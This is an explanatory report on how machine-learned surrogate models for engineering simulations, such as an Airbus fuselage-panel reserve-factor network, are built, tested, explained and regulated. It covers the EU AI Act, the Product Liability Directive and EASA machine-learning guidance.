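# Explaining machine-learned surrogate models in safety-critical engineering design: what regulators need, how explanations are tested with people, and what can be audited

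## What a surrogate does in engineering design and what it means to explain one

In engineering design, a surrogate is a fast model that imitates a slow computer simulation. The simulation it imitates, called the reference simulator, calculates results from physics. A finite-element program, for example, divides a structure into many small pieces and solves the equations for the forces between them. Engineers fit the surrogate to the results of simulations they have already run, and it then estimates results for new inputs almost at once, without repeating the physics calculations. In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) lists aircraft performance, propulsion systems, structural dynamics and flight dynamics among the things the aviation industry models with surrogates.

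Researchers in explainable AI also use "surrogate" to mean a simple model fitted to a complicated one to explain it. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two meanings in their survey, *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, and use the word in the engineering sense.

A surrogate is useful because it runs faster than the full simulation. *Real-Time Prediction of Probabilistic Crack Growth with a Helicopter Component Digital Twin* (2021) describes a surrogate that estimates the stress at the front of a growing crack in about 0.015 seconds, roughly ten thousand times faster than the full simulation. At that speed, a million queries run one after another take about four hours instead of nearly five years.

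### A panel and its reserve factor

An aircraft fuselage is mostly thin skin, stiffened by frames that run around it and stringers that run along it. A piece of skin with its stiffeners is called a panel, and a stress engineer has to show that each panel will hold under the loads it meets in service. The usual measure is the reserve factor. *GTApprox* (Belyaev, Burnaev and colleagues, 2016) defines it for the simplest case as the allowable stress divided by the applied stress. A panel that can bear 300 megapascals and carries 250 has a reserve factor of 1.2. A panel with a reserve factor below 1 is expected to fail.

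*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024), a collaboration between Airbus and the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, describes a neural network trained to predict reserve factors for fuselage panels. The network takes 26 inputs describing the loads, the manoeuvre and the location on the fuselage, and returns six reserve factors, one for each way the panel can fail, such as column buckling or shear failure. A network of this kind makes a good running example because each output is a number with a clear meaning and threshold.

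### How engineers make one

Engineers first choose the inputs and their ranges, such as how much compression and shear to apply at which frames and stringers. The ranges limit where the surrogate is reliable, because neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate poorly. The number of runs needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 26 inputs, trying every combination of just a high and a low value for each would take about 67 million runs.

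So engineers sample the input space. One common scheme, Latin hypercube sampling, divides each input's range into equal slices and puts a point in each slice. Adaptive schemes run a first batch, fit a model, and place the next runs where that model is least certain. Semenova (2025) reviewed 20 studies in *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI* and found that they often used basic or ad hoc sampling instead. Engineers then run the reference simulator at each chosen point, and each run yields one pair of inputs and outputs. Belyaev and colleagues used 200,000 such pairs for a panel surrogate with 20 inputs.

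A program then fits the model, adjusting the numbers inside it until its outputs are close to the simulator's, usually by minimizing the average squared difference. Engineers keep some runs, typically a fifth, out of this step and use them to test the model.

Testing on held-out runs can be misleading. If the held-out runs nearly duplicate the training runs, a network that has only memorised its data will score well. If the held-out runs all come from one corner of the input space, the score is valid only for that corner. Lacasa and colleagues therefore measure how far each test point lies from the nearest training point in the same category of panel. They accept the split only if at least 95% of test points are neither too close to the training data nor too far from it.

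The surrogate then supplies reserve factors to a sizing program, which needs new values for every panel at every step as it reduces the structure's weight.

### Which errors matter

Suppose the simulator gives a panel a reserve factor of 0.96 and the surrogate gives 1.03. The 0.07 error would hardly show on a plot, but it makes a failing panel appear to pass. An error that makes a design look safer than it is is called unconservative. The opposite error, where the surrogate gives 0.96 and the simulator gives 1.03, makes the panel somewhat heavier than necessary, but average squared error penalizes both equally.

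A surrogate can score well overall and still make large errors, as the Airbus network did. On a test set of about a million points, its predictions for one failure mode had an R² of 0.999, where 1 would mean perfect agreement with the reference values. When Lacasa and colleagues looked at the individual errors, they found that most were tiny. Very large errors were rare but more common than a normal distribution would predict, and some were in the unsafe direction. In one set of results, 5% of predictions overstated the reserve factor by more than about 0.043 on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 5, which would be about 50,000 cases in a test set of a million points. The errors also spread much wider at a few stringers than at the rest.

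Engineers can build a safe bias into the model from the start. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (2021) presents networks that provably never fall below the function they imitate, and the method adapts easily to networks that never rise above it. An engineer would want the second kind for a reserve factor. The guarantee covers only the surrogate's error against the simulator, so the surrogate can still overestimate the true reserve factor if the simulator does.

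### Model types, and how far a person can read them

A polynomial adds up multiples of the inputs, their squares and their products. Palar and colleagues count it among the readable models because each coefficient shows how its term affects the output. That works for two or three inputs, but a full quadratic in the panel's 26 inputs has 378 coefficients, which is too many to read. Polynomials are also smooth, so they can't reproduce the jumps that some reserve factors make as the loads or the geometry change.

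A Gaussian process estimates the output at a new point from the simulator's results at similar points. Its main appeal is that it also gives a margin of uncertainty, which widens where runs are sparse. The memory it requires grows with the square of the number of runs, so the standard version does not suit very large training sets. An engineer can see which past runs an estimate is based on, but no short formula shows what each load contributed.

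A person can follow a single decision tree by hand because it is a series of if-then rules, such as "if the shear load is above this value and the skin is thinner than that, the reserve factor is 1.1". A tree ensemble combines the outputs of many such trees, often hundreds, which is too many to follow by hand. Its output also changes in steps, which Belyaev and colleagues consider "completely inappropriate" for optimisers that follow a function's slope.

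A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. Networks can handle many inputs and large training sets, but their individual weights have no physical meaning. Anyone who wants to know why the network returned 1.03 needs a post-hoc explanation, which is computed after training. An attribution, for example, assigns each input a share of the output.

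### Surrogate, simulator and part

In the broad sense, an explanation is any account of why a surrogate gives its outputs, for one prediction or across its whole range. An engineer who asks why a panel has a reserve factor of 1.03 may be asking which inputs led the network to predict that number, which loads drive the result in the finite-element analysis, or what would make the panel itself buckle. An explanation can describe the network correctly and still be wrong about how the physical panel behaves.

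Besides the obvious fitting error, a surrogate can differ from the simulator in how it reaches its answers. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (Saves, Palar and colleagues, 2025) points out that models can reach identical accuracy with completely different internal logic, which researchers call the Rashomon effect. This can happen with the panel because its loads tend to rise and fall together. One network may respond to shear and another to the compression that usually comes with it, and both may score 0.999. If the simulator's result depends on shear rather than compression, a faithful explanation of the second network, one that matches what the network computes, would be correct about the network but false about the simulator.

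Like any analysis, the simulator idealises the real part, assuming nominal thickness and perfect fastenings and taking material data from a handbook. The surrogate inherits all of these idealisations, which is why EASA describes a surrogate that replaces a physics model as "another step away from reality".

Comparing the surrogate directly with the physical part combines the surrogate's error with the simulator's. If the panel's true reserve factor is 0.97, the simulator might give 1.01 and the surrogate 1.04, with both errors in the dangerous direction. Or the simulator might give 1.01 and the surrogate 0.97, because its error happens to cancel the simulator's. An engineer who compared only the surrogate with a physical test would then see perfect agreement and miss both errors. Finding them takes two checks, which structural engineers call verification, comparing a model with its reference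 model, and validation, comparing it with empirical data.

The literature tends to focus on explaining the simulator. Saves and colleagues, for example, say the key objective is to explain the underlying system rather than the surrogate. That seems right for a designer who wants to learn how panels behave, but it is less useful to someone who must approve the surrogate and needs to know what it does where it departs from the physics. Palar and colleagues separate three levels in reliability work (system model, surrogate and explanation technique), but they treat the system model as the true picture of reliability. A certifier cannot accept that so easily, since a real panel can fail at a load the simulator predicts it will survive.

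### Design office, certification file, aircraft

How much these gaps matter depends on what the surrogate's output is for. Airbus used the panel surrogate of Belyaev and colleagues in the early sizing of composite structures for the A350 XWB airliner. The target was an error below 5% for at least 95% of points with reserve factors near 1. In such work, if someone reruns the final design in the simulator, an unconservative error only wastes time, because the final results can still come from the simulator. Even then, the surrogate determines which designs are rerun.

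When the applicant (the organisation seeking approval) submits the surrogate's own output as evidence, however, EASA reasons that the surrogate's accuracy should match the physics model's credibility, or that the applicant should compensate for the difference. Applicants are increasingly tempted to submit such results. *Multifidelity Cross-validation* (2024) describes certification by analysis, in which calculations of quantifiable accuracy support an airworthiness certificate and reduce the need for wind-tunnel and flight tests. These calculations can take several thousand runs of a computationally demanding simulator, and a surrogate reduces that number.

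A surrogate can also run on board an aircraft. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) examines surrogates for collision avoidance, which approximate a large table of recommended manoeuvres rather than a physics solver. Even a heavily reduced version of one such table exceeds 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. The paper's networks, trained on simplified open-source versions of the problem, reproduce at least 97% of the data in the best configurations, and a small lookup table overrides the network wherever it is wrong. The combination is correct at every grid point, but it is not guaranteed to be correct between them. The method relies on checking every table entry, which isn't possible for a panel network with continuous loads because the list of cases is not finite.

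### Who asks, and what they ask

EASA names engineers, certification authorities, safety investigators and end users as the people who need explanations. Pilots rarely use a design surrogate, but a court may well have to examine one. For the panel, the questions would be roughly as follows.

| Who asks | Question | What the answer must cover |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | Which load or dimension should I change to raise the reserve factor? | The simulator, as a guide to the part |
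| Checker (a second engineer who reviews the work) | Does the network respond to the loads that stress theory points to, and where does it go wrong? | The surrogate against the simulator |
| Certifier | Can I accept 1.03 for this panel and this load as evidence that the design meets the rule? | Surrogate, simulator and part |
| Accident investigator | The panel failed at a predicted 1.03. Where did the error come in? | The part first, then back through both models |
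| Court | Who relied on this number, on what grounds, and was that reasonable? | The models and the people who used them |

Most explanation methods are meant for the designer and the checker. For the people further down the table, the answers depend increasingly on documents and decisions. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025), regulators and auditors may demand explanations that demonstrate compliance and come with rigorous documentation. In a dispute, according to *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), an explanation can help settle whether someone applied the right criteria, but this does not establish what the law requires of a design surrogate. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) questions whether an AI system can supply the kind of story that courts expect from a human decision-maker.

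For the panel, much of that story is about people's decisions, such as which load ranges to set and whether to tolerate the wide errors at a few stringers. For this reason, McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, insist that developers tie explanation methods to explanations of the human decisions made during development, which no attribution method can compute.

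Palar and colleagues list as an open challenge for reliability that explanations in safety-critical engineering must be "legally and operationally auditable, not just mathematically sound". An auditor who receives only a chart of what each load contributed to the 1.03 cannot tell which version of the network was used, which simulation runs it was trained on, or who judged the remaining error acceptable, even if the mathematics behind the chart is flawless.

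## Finding out which laws apply to a design surrogate

In the European Union, two kinds of law can apply to a design surrogate. The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) places duties on people who supply or use certain AI systems, before anything has gone wrong. Product liability law applies afterwards, when someone has been hurt and seeks compensation. Regulators of aircraft, reactors and medical devices add rules of their own. Which of these matter depends less on the type of model than on where its output goes, so a person checking a surrogate can work through these questions in order:

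1. What will people use the output for, and does an exclusion apply, such as purely military use?
2. Does the surrogate meet the AI Act's definition of an AI system?
3. Will it be part of a product, or a product in its own right, and could its failure hurt someone?
4. Which law governs that product, and does that law call for an outside body to assess it?
5. Does the surrogate help to run a power, gas, water, heating, traffic or digital network?
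6. If the AI Act treats it as high-risk, which duties follow, and from what date?
7. What does the product's own regulator require of the evidence?
8. Could the finished product injure someone or damage private property?

The early questions can exclude a surrogate only from the AI Act, so the last two questions still need an answer even if it is excluded.

### Intended purpose and exclusions

The answers apply to only one use of a system, because duties under the AI Act depend on the system's intended purpose. The provider sets that purpose in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use, according to the current text of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's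 *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An aircraft maker that trains and uses its own panel network is therefore both a provider and a deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service will not keep a system out of the high-risk category if the provider's advertising promotes those uses. A customer can take on the provider's duties, for example by buying a surrogate meant for early sizing and building it into a safety controller. The original vendor must then supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody was to turn the system into a high-risk one. These requirements come from the European Union's *Regulation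 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026.

The Act does not cover systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. This excludes a surrogate for a fighter's fuselage, but not one for a transport aircraft that airlines also buy. The Act also excludes systems whose sole purpose is scientific research, but a surrogate used to size a part for sale does not qualify because that is commercial engineering. Another exclusion covers research, testing and development of an AI system before its release, so it applies to training the surrogate but not to using it.

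### Whether a surrogate is an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. The panel network seems to fit this definition because it infers reserve factors from loads.

The Commission's separate 2025 guidelines on that definition give a reason for doubt. They exclude some machine-learning models that speed up traditional physics-based simulations, which is nearly a description of a surrogate. Their example is a model that approximates cloud processes in weather forecasting. The stated reason is that such models do not go beyond basic data processing, and the guidelines treat many years of established use as a sign of this.

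There is a good case for giving that treatment to a polynomial fitted to simulation results, since engineers have used such models for decades. The case is weaker for the panel network, especially where its output replaces the simulator's instead of feeding back into it. The Digital Omnibus also supports treating the network as an AI system. Its list of AI types, which assessment bodies use to state what they are competent to assess, includes machine-learning systems that process structured data, and a table of panel loads is structured data. The Commission's guidelines do not bind a court, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the definition means. A cautious applicant would assume that a neural surrogate is an AI system and rely on the next test, where the case for a design-office tool is stronger.

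### Safety components and the design office

Article 6(1) makes an AI system high-risk if it meets two conditions. First, it must be a safety component of a product covered by a law listed in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, the product must require a third-party conformity assessment, meaning an outside body checks it before sale.

Few engineering surrogates are regulated products in themselves. None of the Annex I laws covers general design software. But medical device law covers diagnostic software directly, so it applies if a company sells a surrogate of a blood-flow simulation for diagnosing heart patients.

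For everything else, the answer depends on what "safety component" means. Under the definition as amended by the Omnibus, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. The Omnibus also added two paragraphs to Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of things like performance optimisation, automation or quality control, but under paragraph 1b this exclusion doesn't apply to any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

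The Commission's draft guidelines illustrate the difference with household gas appliances. An AI system that optimises combustion is meant to improve efficiency, but it is a safety component if its failure could lead to carbon monoxide or fire. A system that only schedules the heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because the worst outcome is a cold house or a high bill.

The argument for applying Article 6(1) to the panel network in the design office rests on the consequences of failure. An unconservative error, such as predicting a reserve factor of 1.03 when the simulator gives 0.96, can leave the panel thin enough to buckle in flight. The Commission counts incorrect outputs, including false negatives, as failures. The optimisation exclusion does little to exempt the network, because a reserve factor is a measure of safety even when a program uses it to save weight.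 Article 6(1) also applies whether or not anyone sells the AI system separately from the product, and paragraph 1b refers to "AI systems" in general, without repeating that they have to be components.

The argument against rests on the word "component", which the Commission reads to mean that the system is, or is meant to be, part of the product. The panel network stays on a server in the design office and is not part of the aircraft. The draft's examples of safety components act while a product is in use, by stopping a robot when a person enters its cell, closing lift doors or keeping a car in its lane. On this reading, paragraph 1b only cancels the exclusion in paragraph 1a and creates no new class of system. Under the draft, a system also counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger people in the product's actual context, not just in theory. In a normal design process,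 a simulator rerun, a second engineer's review and often a physical test would all have to miss a wrong output of 1.03 before it could lead to a buckled panel.

The second reading is better. If "component" covered every tool that shaped a product, an AI program that chooses rivets would also be a safety component. The Omnibus's stated reason for changing the definition is that the old one risked extending the high-risk class too far. The point about intervening checks is weaker when an applicant submits the surrogate's output as certification evidence and nobody reruns the simulator, but even then the network is not part of the aircraft.

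This conclusion may not hold. The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, two months before the amended definition appeared in the Official Journal, and even the final version will not be binding. The compliance firm Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), reports that the Commission plans to adopt the guidelines by the end of 2026. The Act does not require providers to record why a design tool falls outside Article 6(1), so many may not do it. But a dated page of reasons would take little time to write and could help if a regulator later disagreed.

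### Why aviation is treated separately

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections, and for most engineers, which section covers their product matters more than the definition of a safety component. Section A includes the laws on lifts, pressure equipment, gas appliances and medical devices. A high-risk system in one of those products must meet the Act's requirements directly. Section B includes the laws on aviation, cars, railways and marine equipment. For high-risk systems in those products, only Article 6(1) and a few procedural articles apply directly, and the Act's main requirements have to be written into each sector's own rules.

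The AI Act reaches aviation through its Article 108, which amends the EU's basic civil aviation law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139. When the Commission adopts certain aviation rules about AI safety components, it must take into account, but need not copy, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108*, the provision took effect on 27 July 2026, and the Omnibus added the same instruction to seven more articles of the aviation law. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for its rulemaking, lists the rules the agency intends to amend, including those on initial airworthiness, under which manufacturers certify new designs. EASA has since proposed detailed specifications for this purpose.

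The aviation entry in Section B is also narrow. It covers the civil aviation law only as it applies to unmanned aircraft, their engines, propellers and parts, and the equipment that controls them remotely. On that wording, an AI system aboard an airliner is not high-risk under Article 6(1), even when it is plainly a safety component. Article 108 has no such limit because it refers to safety components, not high-risk systems, so the requirements can still apply to that system, but only through aviation law.

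Article 108 uses the AI Act's definition of a safety component. If a design surrogate does not meet that definition, the AI Act does not require anyone to write aviation rules about it. EASA can still set conditions for it under its ordinary powers over the evidence applicants submit.

The table applies these tests to the three uses of a surrogate in aviation, with a drone and a pressure vessel for comparison.

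| Where the surrogate works | Part of the product? | High-risk under Article 6(1)? | Where duties about the AI come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design office, sizing airliner panels | No | Probably not | The company's own design procedures |
| Certification file for the airliner | No | Probably not | Aviation rules on evidence |
| On board the airliner, avoiding collisions | Yes | No, on the wording of Annex I | Aviation rules that Article 108 influences |
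| On board a drone, avoiding collisions | Yes | Yes, if the drone needs third-party assessment | Aviation rules that Article 108 influences |
| Protection system of a pressure vessel | Yes | Yes, if the vessel needs third-party assessment | The AI Act directly |

### Surrogates that help to run infrastructure

A surrogate that isn't part of a regulated product can still be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses. Most of these uses involve decisions about people, such as hiring or credit. The entry that matters to engineers covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

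"Management and operation" leaves out most design work, such as using a surrogate to shape a turbine blade. A surrogate probably is a safety component if it replaces the flow simulation in a gas network's control room and closes a valve when the predicted pressure is too high. It probably is not one if it only searches for the cheapest pumping schedule. In its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the draft guidelines as excluding systems that optimise cost or efficiency and perform no direct protective function.

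Annex III also has an exemption that Annex I lacks. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for a later assessment. A provider who relies on this exemption must document the reasoning before release and show it to an authority on request.

### What a high-risk system must document, log and make interpretable

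The high-risk requirements are easiest to follow in a product from Section A. Suppose a company trains a surrogate on stress simulations of an industrial pressure vessel and builds it into the vessel's protection system. The system reads temperatures and pressures, predicts the stress in the wall, and shuts the vessel down if the predicted stress comes too close to the limit. The Commission's draft gives a similar system, which predicts runaway pressure and triggers a shutdown, as an example of a safety component.

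Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before release and keep it up to date. Annex IV sets the minimum contents. For the vessel, they would include:

- the intended purpose, the version, and how the surrogate connects to the sensors and the shutdown valve;
- the system's general logic, the main design choices with their rationale and assumptions, and any trade-offs;
- where the training data came from, how the provider selected and cleaned it, and its main characteristics;
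- the validation and test procedures, the accuracy measures and why they suit the system, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- the known limitations, the foreseeable unintended outcomes, and the measures that let a person oversee the system.

The provider keeps this file for ten years after release. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has not yet produced under the Omnibus.

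Much of the documentation required by Annex IV records human decisions. For example, a provider would have to explain why it trained the surrogate only up to 400 degrees, or why it accepted a larger error near the welds. An investigator would want this information. But the requirement applies to the system as a whole, so Annex IV does not require the provider to explain why the surrogate returned a particular stress value.

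Article 12 partly fills that gap by requiring that the system be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can trace situations in which it might create a risk and monitor how it works. Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. The article does not require a log of every prediction, and a log of outputs that omits the model version or the sensor readings would be of little use for reconstructing a prediction.

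When people say that the AI Act requires explainability, they usually mean Articles 13 and 14. Article 13 requires enough transparency for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The instructions for use must cover accuracy, known limitations and the required input data. "Where applicable", they must also describe the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. The Act defines neither "interpret" nor "explain", and the words "where applicable" leave it arguable whether a provider has to build an explanation function or only describe one that exists.

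Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies, resist over-trusting it, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The article includes interpretation tools as something to take into account when they are available, but does not specify a technique.

Suppose the surrogate predicts a stress of 240 megapascals against a limit of 250. To interpret that number, the operator needs to know how large the error tends to be near the limit, and whether today's temperature is within the training range. A chart that attributes 60% of the prediction to temperature shows neither. It could still help with oversight, for instance by revealing that the prediction depended mostly on a sensor the operator knew to be faulty. A provider could therefore make a reasonable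 case for compliance with Article 13 using error bounds and clear limits of use, without any attribution, but would find it hard to make one using attribution alone.

### The right to an explanation

Article 86 is the only provision in the Act that gives individuals a right to an explanation, and it does not apply to engineering design. It applies when a deployer bases a decision about a person on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The person can then obtain clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

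The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the Act does not cover the surrogates in aircraft and pressure vessels, which come under Annex I, and a passenger is not the subject of a decision about how thick a fuselage panel should be. The article also expressly excludes the critical infrastructure entry in Annex III, so a household that loses its heating because a surrogate closed a valve has no right to an explanation under the Act either.

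Even where the right applies, it concerns the decision, not the inner workings of the model. The Omnibus uses "explanation" even more loosely, to mean an answer from a person who knows. It allows inspectors from the AI Office, a part of the Commission, to ask a company's staff for oral or written explanations of facts and documents. Those powers mostly concern systems built on general-purpose models, so they will apply to few design surrogates.

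### Dates, machinery and missing standards

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

A system already on the market before its compliance date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The Omnibus applies this rule to a type and model of system, so a company may keep selling new units of an unchanged design. It does not specify whether retraining a surrogate on new simulation runs counts as a significant change. It is safer to assume that it can, since retraining may change every output.

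Machinery makers have seen the largest change. The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so the AI Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. This is similar to the route for aviation, but the obligation is firmer because the new machinery rules must "reflect" the AI Act's requirements, not just take them into account.

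The delay is largely due to late technical standards. A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into something an engineer can test. Once the Official Journal has published the standard's reference, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirement. Without such standards, providers have no agreed measure of what counts as transparent or accurate enough.

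The gap also adds to manufacturers' costs. Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps that option for products with high-risk AI only if the manufacturer also follows standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all of the AI requirements. Until those exist, the manufacturer has to pay an outside body to assess the product. The Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that serve both the AI Act and the product laws. By August 2027, the Commission must also publish guidance on combining the two sets of duties and specify where an equivalent product rule can replace one in the AI Act.

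### Product liability and the design records

The AI Act may impose no obligations on a surrogate used only in the design office, but the surrogate may still become an issue in a product liability lawsuit. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, even if no one was negligent. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or the law requires. Only natural persons can claim, and the Directive excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes. An airline therefore cannot use it to recover the cost of a wrecked aircraft, but an injured passenger can sue the manufacturer.

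Suppose the panel with the predicted reserve factor of 1.03 buckles and a passenger is hurt. She has to prove that the aircraft was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but the evidence is in the manufacturer's files. Under Article 9, if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets, which it can protect. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand.

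This reaches further than the AI Act because Article 9 applies whether or not the surrogate counts as an AI system, a safety component or high-risk. It depends on whether a document is relevant to the alleged defect. The product is the aircraft, and the reserve factors help explain the thickness of its skin. The training runs, the test results that showed large errors at a few stringers, and the email in which someone accepted those errors could all be relevant.

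Article 10 gives manufacturers a further reason to disclose evidence. The court presumes that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to hand over evidence as ordered, or if the claimant shows a breach of mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. For a surrogate inside a pressure vessel, a breach of the AI Act's requirements could trigger the presumption.

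Even after full disclosure, the court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The claimant can demonstrate this difficulty more easily when nobody can explain a neural network's behaviour. The manufacturer may rebut any of these presumptions, which gives it a reason to keep readable records.

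The position is less clear if the records never existed. Article 9 covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a company that kept nothing may not have breached a disclosure order. But it would have little evidence to rebut a presumption, and it would struggle to prove the defence that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. That defence is weak for a surrogate's error, because if a rerun in the simulator would have returned 0.96, the defect was discoverable. It has more chance where the simulator itself was wrong for a reason that no one yet understood.

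An explanation of the surrogate can therefore help to establish where an error arose, but it does not excuse the error. An injured passenger who can show that the panel was too weak does not need to know whether the network responded to shear or to compression. Whether an engineer acted reasonably in trusting the figure of 1.03 is a question of negligence law, which the Directive leaves to each country.

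A design record may be needed decades after the design work because the time limits for claims are long. A claimant has three years from when she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to claim expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. This expiry period starts when the particular aircraft is sold, not when it was designed. If engineers sized a panel with a surrogate in 2027 and the manufacturer delivers the aircraft in 2040, claimants can bring ordinary claims until 2050.

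### When the new liability rules begin

The Directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) repeats. The old directive covered products from before that date, so neither directive covered products that reached the market on the day itself. A correction of 7 May 2026 closed this gap by changing the phrase to "after 8 December 2026". Aircraft that reach the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the old rules, even if a panel fails years later.

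Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass the national legislation that puts the Directive into effect. If a country is late, a claimant there generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. The applicant's lawyers therefore have to check the law in each country where a claim is likely. Countries must keep to the Directive's level of protection, but Article 18 allows them to remove the defence based on the state of knowledge, in some cases only for specific types of product.

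### Discovery in the United States

American manufacturers have faced broader disclosure for decades. In federal court, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let each side obtain any non-privileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. This process, called discovery, normally begins once the complaint has made plausible allegations, whereas a European claimant must first present some evidence. American lawyers can also question engineers under oath before trial, so they could ask the person who accepted the errors at the stringers why she did so. The European Directive creates no such right, but it leaves in place any wider national rules on pre-trial disclosure.

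The European rule on missing evidence can be harsher than the American one. If an American company loses electronic records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, a federal judge must find that the company meant to deprive the other side of them before the judge can tell the jury to presume they were unfavourable. Under the Directive, a manufacturer that fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered faces a presumption that its product is defective, and the claimant does not have to prove intent.

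## Writing explanation requirements from aviation guidance

The AI Act leaves most questions about an aircraft surrogate to aviation rules, and aviation has the most detailed regulatory text on explaining machine learning. Most of that text is in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, its March 2024 guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning. The paper lists numbered objectives, nearly all beginning "The applicant should". Many come with an "anticipated means of compliance", EASA's early view of how an applicant could meet the objective.

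The objectives are not binding. EASA can apply them to a project through a special condition, which adds requirements where existing rules don't cover a new technology, or through a Certification Review Item, which records how the agency and the applicant deal with a specific point. By 2023, EASA was applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

### Classifying the surrogate

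An applicant first classifies the system under objective CL-01 and justifies the classification. The classification scale measures how much authority passes from a person to the system.

| Level | What the AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps a person gather or analyse information | Better detection of nearby traffic |
| 1B | Helps a person choose between options | A suggested diversion route |
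| 2A | Acts under a person's direction, and the person can override everything | Setting up the aircraft for its approach |
| 2B | Makes some decisions itself and shares out tasks with the person as they go | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Acts alone unless an alert prompts a person to step in | One operator supervising a fleet of drones |
| 3B | Acts with nobody overseeing it | Fully autonomous flight |

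Issue 02 sets objectives only for Levels 1 and 2. It also covers only models that stop learning before approval, which suits a panel network that engineers train once and then freeze.

A network that predicts reserve factors for a stress engineer belongs at Level 1A, where EASA places prediction by interpolation or extrapolation. If the tool also compared several skin thicknesses and proposed one, it would move to 1B. The network stays at 1A if the sizing program uses an ordinary optimiser to change the thickness automatically in response to the network's output, because the applicant classifies only the system that contains machine learning and leaves out tasks that belong to conventional software. This separation is a little artificial, since changing the thickness is the whole purpose of the prediction. The automatic change looks like Level 2A, and EASA tells applicants to assume the higher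 level when in doubt.

The level is separate from severity, which EASA handles through an assurance level that determines how rigorous the development must be. For aircraft systems, assurance level A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, and the demands decrease from there to level D. EASA will initially accept supervised learning, the kind used for the panel network, only in items below levels A and B. A collapsing panel could destroy an aircraft, so a literal reading might rule out the network. However, these levels are for systems and software, and structural engineers don't normally assign them to an analysis method. EASA acknowledges this gap in its passage on surrogates and says it intends to define a general way to determine criticality for fields that lack one.

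### Two audiences for explanations

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time. Its objectives EXP-01 to EXP-09 are mostly for developers, certifiers and investigators, who want detail about the model's inner workings. EXP-10 to EXP-19 are for pilots, controllers and other end users, who want information they can act on during their work.

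The stress engineer who reads 1.03 off a screen fits both descriptions. She has a developer's technical background, and she also counts as a user because EASA's term "operational" covers any activity in which people use the system, not just flying.

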